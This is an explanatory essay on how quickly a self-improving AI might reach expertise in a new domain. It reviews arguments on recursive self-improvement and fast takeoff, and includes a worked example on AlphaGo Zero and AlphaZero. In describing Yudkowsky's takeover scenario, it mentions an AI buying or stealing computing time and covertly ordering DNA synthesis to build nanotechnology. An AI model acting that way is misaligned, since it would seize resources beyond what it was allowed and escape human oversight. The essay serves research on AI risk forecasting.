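# How quickly could a self-improving AI become expert in a new domain?

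## What does it mean for an AI to specialise and become expert?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system specialises when it or its developers direct its training, practice or study at one domain to improve its performance there. A domain is a field of skill with its own tasks and standards, such as chess, software security or synthetic chemistry. The system is expert when it performs the domain's real tasks as well as experienced human professionals do. Test scores only approximate this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, pre-release test results often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

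How quickly an AI can specialise matters to forecasts of risk. Some accounts of catastrophe assume that an AI lacking a dangerous skill today could acquire it within days or weeks once it tried. If so, a system's present weaknesses give little reason to think it is safe. Sceptics reply that learning a profession takes long practice, and that computers can't speed up much of that practice.

### The claim, strong and weak

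The strong form comes from a scenario that was common a decade or two ago, especially in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes it: a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power. The system gets there through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improved version makes the next round of improvements. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviewed research on human expertise and reached a more guarded version. Sotala found no meaningful lower bound on the time an AI would need to become superhuman, and so judged it plausible that AI systems could become major or even dominant actors in "mere days or weeks". But the lack of a known lower bound is weak evidence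 for fast learning, because it is equally consistent with a learning time of ten years.

Both writers have general ability in mind. Applied to a single domain, the strong claim is that an AI that is poor at synthetic chemistry today could work at an expert level within days or weeks, with modest computing power and little outside help.

Weaker forms of the claim allow more time and resources. Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* describes a laboratory that has trained AI able to replace all its human employees. The laboratory could then multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and if those AIs did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. For one domain, the corresponding claim is that an AI could become expert in months, using a laboratory's chips, data and staff. That would still be quick, though new human hires are a useful baseline. In a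 November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guessed that the company's new hires become net productive within six months. They bring years of schooling, but a language model also starts with a great deal of prior training.

In the same interview, Sutskever argued that people should picture a superintelligence as a fast learner rather than a finished expert. He compared it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little, goes out to become a programmer or a doctor, and learns partly by trial and error on the job. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They distinguish AI that can do tasks from AI that can learn to do them, and propose measuring the second kind by how fast it acquires new skills. On this view, the time a system would need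 to learn each skill it lacks is a much better measure of its power than the skills it has today.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems discussed here are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes.

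Developers begin with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is called a base model. Post-training covers all the changes developers make to the model's weights after that. It needs less computing power than pre-training but a good deal of human labour, and since early 2025 it has accounted for a growing share of the improvement in AI systems.

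Another growing share of a model's ability comes from the computing power it uses while it runs. Many current models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they can write more. Developers also add scaffolding, software that lets the model plan, use tools and act over many steps. A model that works this way is called an agent.

### Four routes to a skill

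Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. A developer might, for instance, train a general model on a large collection of radiological images. The examples can come from human experts or from a stronger model, and learning from a stronger model is called distillation. A less expensive variant, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the added weights to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

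In reinforcement learning, the system tries things and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make higher-reward attempts more likely, so it doesn't need example answers. The reward can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. In self-play, the system generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself. All these methods need a way to score attempts, and many professions lack a cheap and reliable one.

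With in-context learning, a model immediately applies material in its current input, such as a manual or a few worked examples, without changing its weights. The context window limits how much material the input can hold. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels, according to Transformer. The model loses what it learned this way when the input is cleared, unless something stores it.

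An agent can write notes on what worked, or use retrieval, which means searching a database and adding the results to its input. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation may together come to function like learning on the job. It is less clear whether the result counts as expertise. Research that Sotala reviews finds that human experts mostly recognise a situation and know what to do, while novices reason through the options and often miss what matters. A model with a manual in its context is somewhat like a novice with an excellent handbook, but it reads very fast, which may close much of the gap in domains where the handbook is good.

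Tools can perform a skill for an AI as well as support the skills it already has. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that for a fixed budget a specialist will usually beat a generalist, because unrelated tasks compete for the network's capacity and training on one can harm performance on another. Their standard example is AlphaFold, which was built to predict protein structures. If they are right, the quickest way for a general system to gain some kinds of expertise is to build or borrow a specialist model and call on it when needed, without mastering the domain itself.

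### Who decides to specialise

Today, developers direct most of an AI's specialisation. They pick the domain, collect the examples, design the reward and pay for the chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which a company gathers feedback, fine-tunes a new version, evaluates it and then releases it. The weights do not change between releases, so the model learns nothing lasting from its conversations with users. As a result, a deployed system is often no better on its 500th day than on its first, according to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*

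An agent can already choose to read a manual or keep notes in the course of a task. Deciding to change its own weights is a larger step. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, sets three conditions for a system that improves itself better than its makers could:

- After pre-training it keeps adding knowledge to its weights without catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier abilities.
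- It generates its own training material, and gains more from this than from what humans have already produced.
- It determines for itself which learning method to use.

The first condition is close to what researchers call continual learning, which means adding lasting skills during use without losing earlier ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning through weight updates may be nearer than most people assume, if recent techniques work at larger scale. To specialise on its own initiative, even a system that met all of Yang's conditions would have to notice that it lacked a skill and have a reason to want it. It would also need chips, training software and access to its weights or a copy of them, all of which people currently control.

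### Learning, and three things that resemble it

Suppose a model writes poor code in an obscure programming language, but writes good code once a user adds a line to the request telling it to check each function against the language's rules. The user has brought out a skill the model already had, which is called elicitation. If the language had instead appeared after pre-training ended, and the model became competent only after practising on thousands of exercises, the model would have learned a new skill.

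Once a model is competent in a programming language, it may write in a minute what takes a programmer a day. How fast it applies the skill is not evidence of how long the skill took to acquire. If the model then needs half as many exercises to learn the next unfamiliar language, it has become a better learner, and recursive self-improvement would have to produce that change repeatedly.

People often use evidence about one of these in arguments about another. If a model already has most of a skill, an afternoon of fine-tuning may raise its score from poor to excellent. That result can be mistaken for very fast learning, but the same afternoon spent on a domain missing from the model's training data might achieve almost nothing.

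### Three measures of speed

Calendar time is the measure that matters to anyone hoping to notice and respond. Computing power, counted in calculations or hours of chip use, determines who can afford the learning. The third measure is experience, meaning how many examples, games or experiments the learner gets through. A learner that gains much skill from little experience has high sample efficiency. *Ilya Sutskever: From the Age of Scaling to the Age of Research*, a written summary of the interview, recounts how Sutskever illustrated this with two programmers. One practises for 10,000 hours and dominates programming competitions, while the other practises for 100 hours and goes on to have the better career. Sutskever likened current models to an extreme case of the first programmer.

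How quickly a model learns depends on whether we measure the human writing it needs, the computing power it uses or the calendar time it takes. Yang wanted a model to absorb the contents of just 265 articles and books. Training directly on so little text works badly, so Yang had a second language model pick out the people, places and ideas in each text and write new passages about how they relate. Yang then trained the first model on the resulting 455 million tokens of synthetic text. The model's accuracy on questions about the books rose by roughly the same amount each time the synthetic text doubled. The method needed very little human writing but a great deal of computing power, since two models had to process hundreds of millions of tokens to extract what a person would get from reading the books. The calendar time depended on how many chips were available.

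### A simple estimate

A rough formula connects these quantities:

**time to expertise = preparation + (trials needed × time per trial ÷ trials run in parallel) + time to update the model**

Preparation covers gathering material, building somewhere to practise and working out how to score attempts. A trial is one attempt at a task and the feedback on it. Feedback is essential because people who practise without it tend to repeat their mistakes, as Sotala notes from the research on expertise. The number of trials needed depends on sample efficiency and on how much of the skill is already latent, and is usually the hardest term to know in advance. Parallel trials are carried out at the same time by separate copies of the system. The last term is the time it takes to use the results to update the system's weights or write notes.

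In an invented example, preparation takes 50 hours, the skill needs 10,000 one-hour trials, 100 copies practise at once, and updating takes 50 hours in all. Practice then lasts 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 hours, and the total is 200 hours, a little over eight days. With 1,000 copies, practice falls to 10 hours and the total to 110, and preparation and updating account for 100 of those hours. The amount of experience and the computing power used for practice stay the same, because the copies still work through 10,000 hours of trials between them.

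The formula can underestimate how long learning takes, because it treats every trial as independent. A chemist chooses each experiment in light of the last, and reinforcement learning alternates between practice and updates. Trials that depend on earlier ones cannot run in parallel with them. Suppose the 10,000 one-hour trials fall into 50 rounds of 200, and each round builds on the one before. Then no more than 200 copies can work at once, practice takes at least 50 hours, and the total with 1,000 copies is 150 hours instead of 110. That delay is modest, but if each trial took a week, as it might when something has to grow or react, the same 50 rounds would take at least 50 weeks, however many laboratories worked at once.

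## Why do some expect expertise within days or weeks?

An AI could become expert within days only if most of the terms in that formula were small, with quick preparation, few or very short trials, and little waiting between rounds. Writers who expect such speed rarely argue for it term by term. Some argue that an AI would first make itself a much better learner and would then find any single domain easy. Others compare machines with human experts, or cite the human brain as proof that one learning algorithm can master almost any subject.

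### Improving the learner first

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned this into a question about returns, asking how much extra mental work an AI gains when it uses its mental work to improve its own hardware or algorithms.

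Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. He does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. When atoms split, they release neutrons, which split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, the reaction grows. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had averaged 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

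The speed of growth depends on how long each cycle of self-improvement takes and how much it adds. An AI that can improve itself by rewriting its own software has a shorter cycle than one that has to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky's fast scenario assumes that the AI can gain a great deal from rewriting its code, or from buying or stealing time on existing computers.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes of self-improvement. In the first, returns are poor because each further gain takes exponentially more work. If improvement equals the logarithm of the work invested, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement, and reinvesting those raises the total only to 6.915. In the second, returns are good enough for steady growth, like that of the world economy. In the third, they are so good that the AI far surpasses people. Yudkowsky's main evidence for the third is that evolution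 did not need ten times as long for each successive step towards the human brain. People have also made all their progress since the invention of farming without being able to enlarge their brains or speed them up, which an AI could do. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", although he says a longer version reaches roughly the same conclusion.

In the fast scenario, the AI gains expertise as a by-product of becoming more intelligent, without spending time learning biochemistry. Once it is intelligent enough, it works out how to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to laboratories, and uses the molecules they send back to build advanced nanotechnology. AlphaFold did later master protein structure prediction, but its developers trained it on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Yudkowsky also notes that some of the laboratories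 take 72 hours to fill an order. At that rate, the AI could run about ten experiments in a month if each depended on the result of the last, so the scenario works only if it needs very few.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar argument in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique that first reconstructs the argument, its core is a simple formula:

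**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Once an AI does part of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be lower for machines than for brains. He also expects almost any intelligent system to seek more intelligence, because intelligence helps with almost any goal.

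Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence too, because a system would make the easiest improvements first. Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 1 and, with no outside help, at first improves at a rate of 10% a day. If recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence doubles about once a week and reaches roughly 1,100 after 70 days. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI gains a steady 0.1 a day and reaches 8 after 70 days.

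The example takes days only because it assumes growth of 10% a day. At 10% a year, the same exponential curve would double every seven years. Bostrom's formula has no units, so it doesn't show which rate is more realistic. A commenter on *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that software changes alone might improve an AI between tenfold and a thousandfold before it needed slow and expensive new hardware. The commenter worried mainly about a hundredfold improvement over six to twelve months, rather than a ten-thousandfold improvement in a few days.

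### Sotala's argument from human expertise

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* bears more directly on learning a domain, because Sotala starts from what human experts have that novices lack. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An expert has a large store of mental representations and can use them to simulate what might happen.
2. A machine could store more representations and run larger simulations than a person.
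3. It could also build up its store faster, in many domains by studying records.
4. It could begin with the domains that help it improve its own software.

A mental representation is whatever the mind holds about a kind of thing or situation, including what to expect and how to respond. Sotala's revised manuscript gives an example from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot for a small fire and strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement that nobody had known about. He was uneasy because the scene did not match his representation of a kitchen fire, not because he had worked out where the fire was.

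When a situation is unfamiliar, experts run a mental simulation. Klein found that these simulations are small, usually with about three causes and six steps. One professor predicted fairly well how the Polish economy would respond to the end of socialism by thinking through only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. People with less expertise named two of the three but could not run a simulation.

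Klein suspects that the limit comes from working memory, the amount a mind can hold and use at once. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, so Sotala argues that an AI with a large working memory could run much richer simulations and learn more complicated skills as a whole. But he adds that more memory chips alone would not enlarge a simulated brain's working memory. In people, working memory seems to depend partly on telling relevant information from irrelevant, so a machine might need better algorithms to gain this advantage.

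An AI might also attend to several things at once. A human forecaster who looks into a side question can lose track of the main one. An AI could give each side question to a separate process and have another process combine the answers. As evidence, Sotala cites a forecasting tournament in which teams did better than individuals by at most 0.10 on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and a guesser scores 0.5. That gain is useful, but small compared with the claim that an AI could master professions in weeks.

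The third advantage is thorough study. Chess players improve most by going through grandmasters' games, predicting each move, and working out what they missed when they were wrong. People can keep this up only for short periods, while a machine with enough computing power could do it with everything it observed. Pre-training a language model is a similar exercise on text. But language models still need far more text than any person reads, so studying every experience does not by itself enable a learner to learn from little data.

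Sotala also sees no reason to think that humans already learn nearly as fast as possible. The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the slowness of neurons all limit human brains, and these limits are unrelated to the point at which more intelligence stops helping. Child prodigies reach an adult professional's level with much less training than adults need. Prodigies still take years, though, so they are better evidence that learning times vary than that weeks would be enough.

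### Twenty times faster than Lee Sedol

Sotala's preprint makes one direct comparison of learning times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year in total before its matches against Lee Sedol, who had been a professional since 1995. Sotala took this to mean that AlphaGo had learned twenty times faster.

This comparison measures only calendar time. AlphaGo could play many games against itself at once, so it played far more games than Lee could in a lifetime. It probably learned more slowly per game. Lee was also already an expert for most of those twenty years, and AlphaGo's year depended on a team of engineers and many chips. Even if we accept the twentyfold advantage, it would shorten ten years of training to six months. Shortening it to two weeks would require an advantage of about 260-fold.

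Sotala recognised that available hardware might hold an AI back. He suggested that the AI could first specialise in programming, mathematics and theoretical computer science, then use those skills to write more efficient software for itself. These domains are sensible starting points because an AI can practise them without waiting for much from the outside world. He also suggested that combining theorem-proving software with reinforcement learning might eventually produce superhuman mathematicians.

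### What a missing lower bound can show

The preprint concludes that, apart from trivial physical limits, nobody has found a practical lower bound on how long an AI would need to become superhuman. So it might take only days, but the lack of a known bound doesn't make that likely. Few people expect a cure for Alzheimer's disease next week, even though nobody can prove that it will take longer.

The lack of a known minimum learning time matters to anyone who has to guarantee safety. If a safety plan depends on an AI needing at least a year to learn something, somebody should be able to explain why it could not take less. That is sometimes possible for domains that require a long series of slow experiments, although a clever learner might need fewer of them.

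Sotala partly avoids this problem because his AI chooses its own subjects. He accepts that physics would probably need new experiments, but suggests that an AI might get all the power it needed from the domains that are quickest to learn. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that an AI could gain *some* dangerous skill in days than that it could gain *any* skill it lacks. A safety argument that relies on an AI's weakness in one slow-to-learn domain may therefore still hold, as long as the AI can't do the same harm with skills it could learn faster.

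In the manuscript revised after peer review, Sotala drops the AlphaGo comparison, the claim about lower bounds and the reference to days or weeks. Sotala instead writes that the speed would depend on how quickly better algorithms and hardware became available. Progress could be very fast if the AI only had to scale up what it already did, for example by running larger simulations, but would presumably be slower if each advance took a new idea. This version is easier to defend, and it doesn't specify how long the process would take.

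### The argument from generality

Byrnes emphasizes that humans can learn chemistry even though they did not evolve to do it. The same brain design, without modification, produced farming, science, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. A person can learn industrial design without anyone first developing a new version of the brain.

Byrnes uses the point to distinguish three expectations about AI. Many economists think people will have to do research and development to fit AI to each new kind of work. Many AI researchers think AI will eventually do that research itself. Byrnes thinks a sufficiently general AI will not need that research and will work out each new job much as a person does. His example is a person who operates an unfamiliar robot by remote control and improves rapidly within a few hours.

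Comparing humans with chimpanzees also suggests that small changes in design can greatly affect learning. Sotala reports Yudkowsky's observation that the human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Another commenter on *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* used the comparison to dispute the claim that brains are already close to the best possible design. The commenter argued that whatever supposedly stops AI from pulling away from humans should also have stopped humans from pulling away from other animals.

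All of this is good evidence that a general learner can become a chemist, but much weaker evidence that it can do so quickly. A human chemist needs years of training, even with textbooks that set out what earlier chemists took centuries to discover. The robot operator improves in hours because they had already learned most of the skill from a lifetime of seeing and moving. A general AI would also benefit from earlier learning, and would have a large head start in domains that people have written about at length.

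Another advantage of an AI is that only one copy has to learn. Every new human chemist starts from the beginning, but the owner of a trained AI can run as many copies as their chips allow. It can therefore make sense to spend far more on training one AI than anyone would spend on educating one student.

### A new kind of learning algorithm

Byrnes doubts that language models will ever become that general. He thinks developers are using enormous amounts of computing power and labour to make up for a missing ingredient. He expects that ingredient to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure. Byrnes thinks it runs a single, mostly uniform learning algorithm that is simple enough for our rather small genome to specify, though nobody yet knows how the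 algorithm works.

Once researchers find such an algorithm, Byrnes expects very fast progress. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years. None of this, in his view, requires recursive self-improvement. He thinks such AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but he isn't very confident.

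The essay does not defend the estimate of computing power or the view that language models will fall short, and Byrnes accepts that he could be wrong about language models. But the brain learns with little energy and data, so it would be rash to assume that AI will always need as much of both as it does today.

The brain is a less helpful example for speed. Byrnes's graphics card would run an AI at human speed, and a person takes about two decades from birth to become a chemist. To learn faster, the AI would have to run much faster than a person, or many copies would have to pool what they learned. Both seem possible with a data centre full of chips, but the brain does neither, so it can't show how well they would work. The 30 person-years also measure researchers' labour, which would take a team of ten three years.

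### Would slower learners come first?

One reply is that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would probably have found it already. Byrnes associates this reply with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated the speed of AI progress with Yudkowsky in 2021. Christiano expects gradual progress, with weaker systems changing the world a good deal before the strongest ones arrive. Companies competing for a valuable technology tend to make each improvement as soon as they can, which leaves few large jumps for later. On this view, an AI that could master chemistry in a week would come after others that needed a year and then a few months, so people would see the learning time fall.

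Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcase wheels are a weak example, since nobody was spending billions to find them. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a hard problem can still have a simple answer, because many elegant proofs took a lot of work to find. A fairly simple learning algorithm could be just as hard to discover.

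Christiano's view has the better historical record, but gradual progress can still be quick, as the Planned Obsolescence essay on continuous progress argues. Progress can also be smooth overall, as Christiano expects, and still be sudden in one domain. An AI might improve steadily for years, then go from poor to expert in an obscure programming language in an afternoon because it had already learned nearly everything the language required.

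### Expertise as a mass of separate content

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that there is a single thing called intelligence that an AI could improve and then apply everywhere. He sees expertise as a large collection of particular facts, methods and exceptions, each learned separately. A chemist knows thousands of them and a lawyer knows thousands of others, which neither could have gained just by being clever. In his view, an AI that lacked a profession's knowledge would have to acquire it piece by piece, as people do.

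Yudkowsky attributes a related view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson has not confirmed it. In this view, no single AI could contribute more than a tiny fraction of the world's progress, so AI would speed up the whole economy instead of outpacing it. Growth would still be fast: by Yudkowsky's account, Hanson has predicted that the economy would double every one to twelve months.

Music lessons provide some evidence for both sides. In a study that Sotala cites, children who already played one instrument learned a second one faster, perhaps because they no longer had to think about reading the notes. Part of the skill carried over, but they still had to learn the new instrument.

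The best reply to Hanson is that an AI can learn unrelated pieces of content at the same time. If a profession consists of 10,000 unrelated facts and methods, 100 copies of an AI could each learn 100 of them in parallel. An AI might therefore have a great deal to learn, as Hanson's view implies, and still learn it quickly. Somebody would still have to combine what the copies learned in one system, which is difficult as long as new training can damage old skills. The content also has to be available. Language models have been trained on much of what professions have written down, but only the people who do the work know the rest.

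### What an AI cannot get by rewriting itself

Benthall aims at the idea that an AI could become superhuman mainly by modifying itself. Becoming better in any domain, he argues, partly means becoming better at predicting it, and a chemist who can't predict what a reaction will produce is not much of a chemist. He models prediction with Bayes' rule, which gives the confidence that an ideal reasoner should have in a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

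**P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)**

P(H) is the reasoner's confidence before seeing the data, known as the prior. P(D|H) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how probable they are across all the hypotheses. Such a reasoner can improve in only four ways:

- It can do the calculation more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can do the calculation faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
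- It can start with a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without data.
- It can get better data, and here there is no known ceiling, but the data have to come from outside.

An AI that only rewrote its own code would eventually run out of improvements, and would then need chips and data. If these became harder to get, its progress would slow. Benthall says the argument is not decisive, and suggests that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

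The weak point is that perfect accuracy and the limits of hardware could both be far above where an AI starts, so it might pass human experts well before it reached either. Benthall's point about the prior is true by definition, but an AI that starts learning chemistry can use what it has learned from other subjects as its prior, which may be very good. His point about data is the strongest of the four. An AI may be able to learn quickly from good records that already exist, but clever programming won't produce missing ones.

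### The limits of prediction

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whom Sotala quotes, argues that the world itself limits how useful intelligence can be. Small errors in a forecast grow as it reaches further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. If the errors in a weather model doubled every day, forecasting ten days further ahead would take measurements about 1,000 times as precise.

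Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them. In the forecasting tournament, the best forecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, and they probably did not consider vastly more factors. What counts as predictable also changes. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. Experts also seldom need a complete forecast, since they can watch what happens and adjust.

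Human professionals already perform at expert level, so the limits of prediction can't prevent a machine from reaching it. Those limits do restrict how far an AI could surpass people.

Unpredictability can still slow learning down, because it makes feedback less informative. An investor, for example, can make a good decision and lose money. A learner therefore has to average over many attempts to find out which of two methods works better, and halving the difference between the methods makes the number of attempts needed about four times as large. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose work Sotala also reviews, include long-term political forecasting and picking individual stocks among the domains where people can learn practically nothing from experience. A week of practice in those domains would probably help an AI little more than twenty years of practice would help a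 person.

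## How fast have AI systems mastered domains they can practise in alone?

The best-known cases of very fast learning are in board games. In 2017 and 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published two programs that started with only the rules of a game and became stronger than any human player within hours or days. AlphaGo Zero played Go, in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. AlphaZero applied a more general version of the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Both systems are old, but DeepMind published much of what their speed depended on, including how many games they played and many of the chips they used.

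### How a program teaches itself to play

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero's neural network and search procedure improve each other. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every possible move (p) and a forecast of the result (v), which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are worthless at first.

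Before each move, the search procedure, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs 1,600 short simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation favours moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the average for each move that led there. By the end, most of the simulations have gone to the moves that led to the best positions. The share of simulations that each move received (π) is usually a much better guide to good play than the network's initial ratings.

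The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights (θ) to reduce this error:

**error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²**

Here z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the first term is large when the forecast is wrong. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third term, multiplied by a small constant c, penalises large network weights, which helps stop the network from memorising its games.

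Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but a look-ahead search devotes 60% of its simulations to it. Training then raises the network's probability for that move. If the network predicted a result of 0.2 and the player won, which counts as 1, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the network's predictions for similar positions. The improved network guides the next search, which finds better moves for the network to learn from. Nobody has to judge the moves, because the rules determine who won.

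### Hours of training, centuries of play

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and which groups of stones can survive. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second, larger network trained for 40 days and became stronger still.

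AlphaZero was even quicker at chess and shogi. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, after two. In Go it needed 30 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee. Stockfish relied on evaluation rules that strong human players had refined over decades. The fully trained AlphaZero played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

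These hours mean little without the number of games played. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run. Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), an earlier account of AlphaZero, reports 44 million games in nine hours of chess training and 24 million in twelve hours of shogi. The table gives estimates of how many games each program had played when it overtook the earlier champion, assuming a steady pace. The last column shows how long a person would take to play as many games at ten a day, every day.

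| Program and game | Champion overtaken | Training time by then | Games by then | Human playing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours | about 2.5 million | about 670 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | about 19 million | about 5,200 years |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | about 3.8 million | about 1,000 years |

Ten games a day is a high estimate, since a serious game of Go can take hours. But human players also learn from teachers, books and other people's games, and Silver and colleagues point out that human knowledge of Go comes from millions of games over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover that knowledge from scratch, so the number of games it played is closer to the total for a whole tradition of players than to the total for one professional. Even so, a human who can learn from that tradition needs far fewer than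 a million games to become a professional.

The programs could play so many games so quickly because they ran many at once. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, to generate AlphaZero's games, and 16 newer TPUs to train its network. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours, or 20,000 chip-hours of generating games, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to generate those games.

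AlphaGo Zero needed a similarly large number of machines. It spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. If a game lasted 200 moves, its 4.9 million games would take more than 12 years to play one after another, so about 1,500 would have had to run at once to fit into three days. AlphaGo Zero used the four TPUs that people often associate with it in its matches, after training.

More chips would have sped up training only up to a point. AlphaGo Zero played in batches of 25,000 games, so its 4.9 million games made up 196 batches, or one every 22 minutes. The best network so far generated the games, and a newly trained network replaced it only after winning more than 55% of a 400-game trial. If each batch had to wait for the one before and each game took 80 seconds, training would have taken more than four hours even with unlimited chips, not counting the time to update the network.

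The three days also exclude preparation. DeepMind had worked on Go for years, and its researchers set this run's search procedure using a network from a preliminary one. AlphaZero is better evidence because its developers used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games. Moving to a new game therefore took little more than encoding its rules and the layout of its board and moves. Within this family of games, a general method could specialise in hours, given thousands of chips.

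But AlphaZero did not become a better learner from one game to the next. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game from random weights, so learning chess gave it no head start at shogi. In their blog post *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that AI systems that were very skilled at one task often failed when researchers changed the task even slightly.

Later programs needed less computing power. KataGo, an open-source Go program that also learns through self-play, overtook two earlier superhuman programs after 513 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics chip running for about 17 months. Its developer helped it learn more from each game, partly by hand-designing some of the information the network receives and by training it to also predict things such as who will own each point on the board.

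### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

The results reopened an argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson, who sees expertise as a mass of separately learned content. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson, because the program got better when DeepMind discarded all human knowledge of Go beyond the rules. The need for such knowledge, accumulated over centuries, was supposed to stop an AI from advancing quickly in many domains.

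Yudkowsky also thought the simplicity of the design was evidence against Hanson's view. One laboratory had mastered Go with one network and one search procedure, whereas he took Hanson's view to imply that fitting AI to a domain should take many specialised components from many companies, so no single laboratory should get far ahead. Go programs had gone from hopeless against professionals to far beyond them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky had emphasised recursive self-improvement in the earlier debate, and he admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress this fast.

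He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise alone. Humans had the same information and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He wrote that anyone who relied on the outside world to slow AI down should state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

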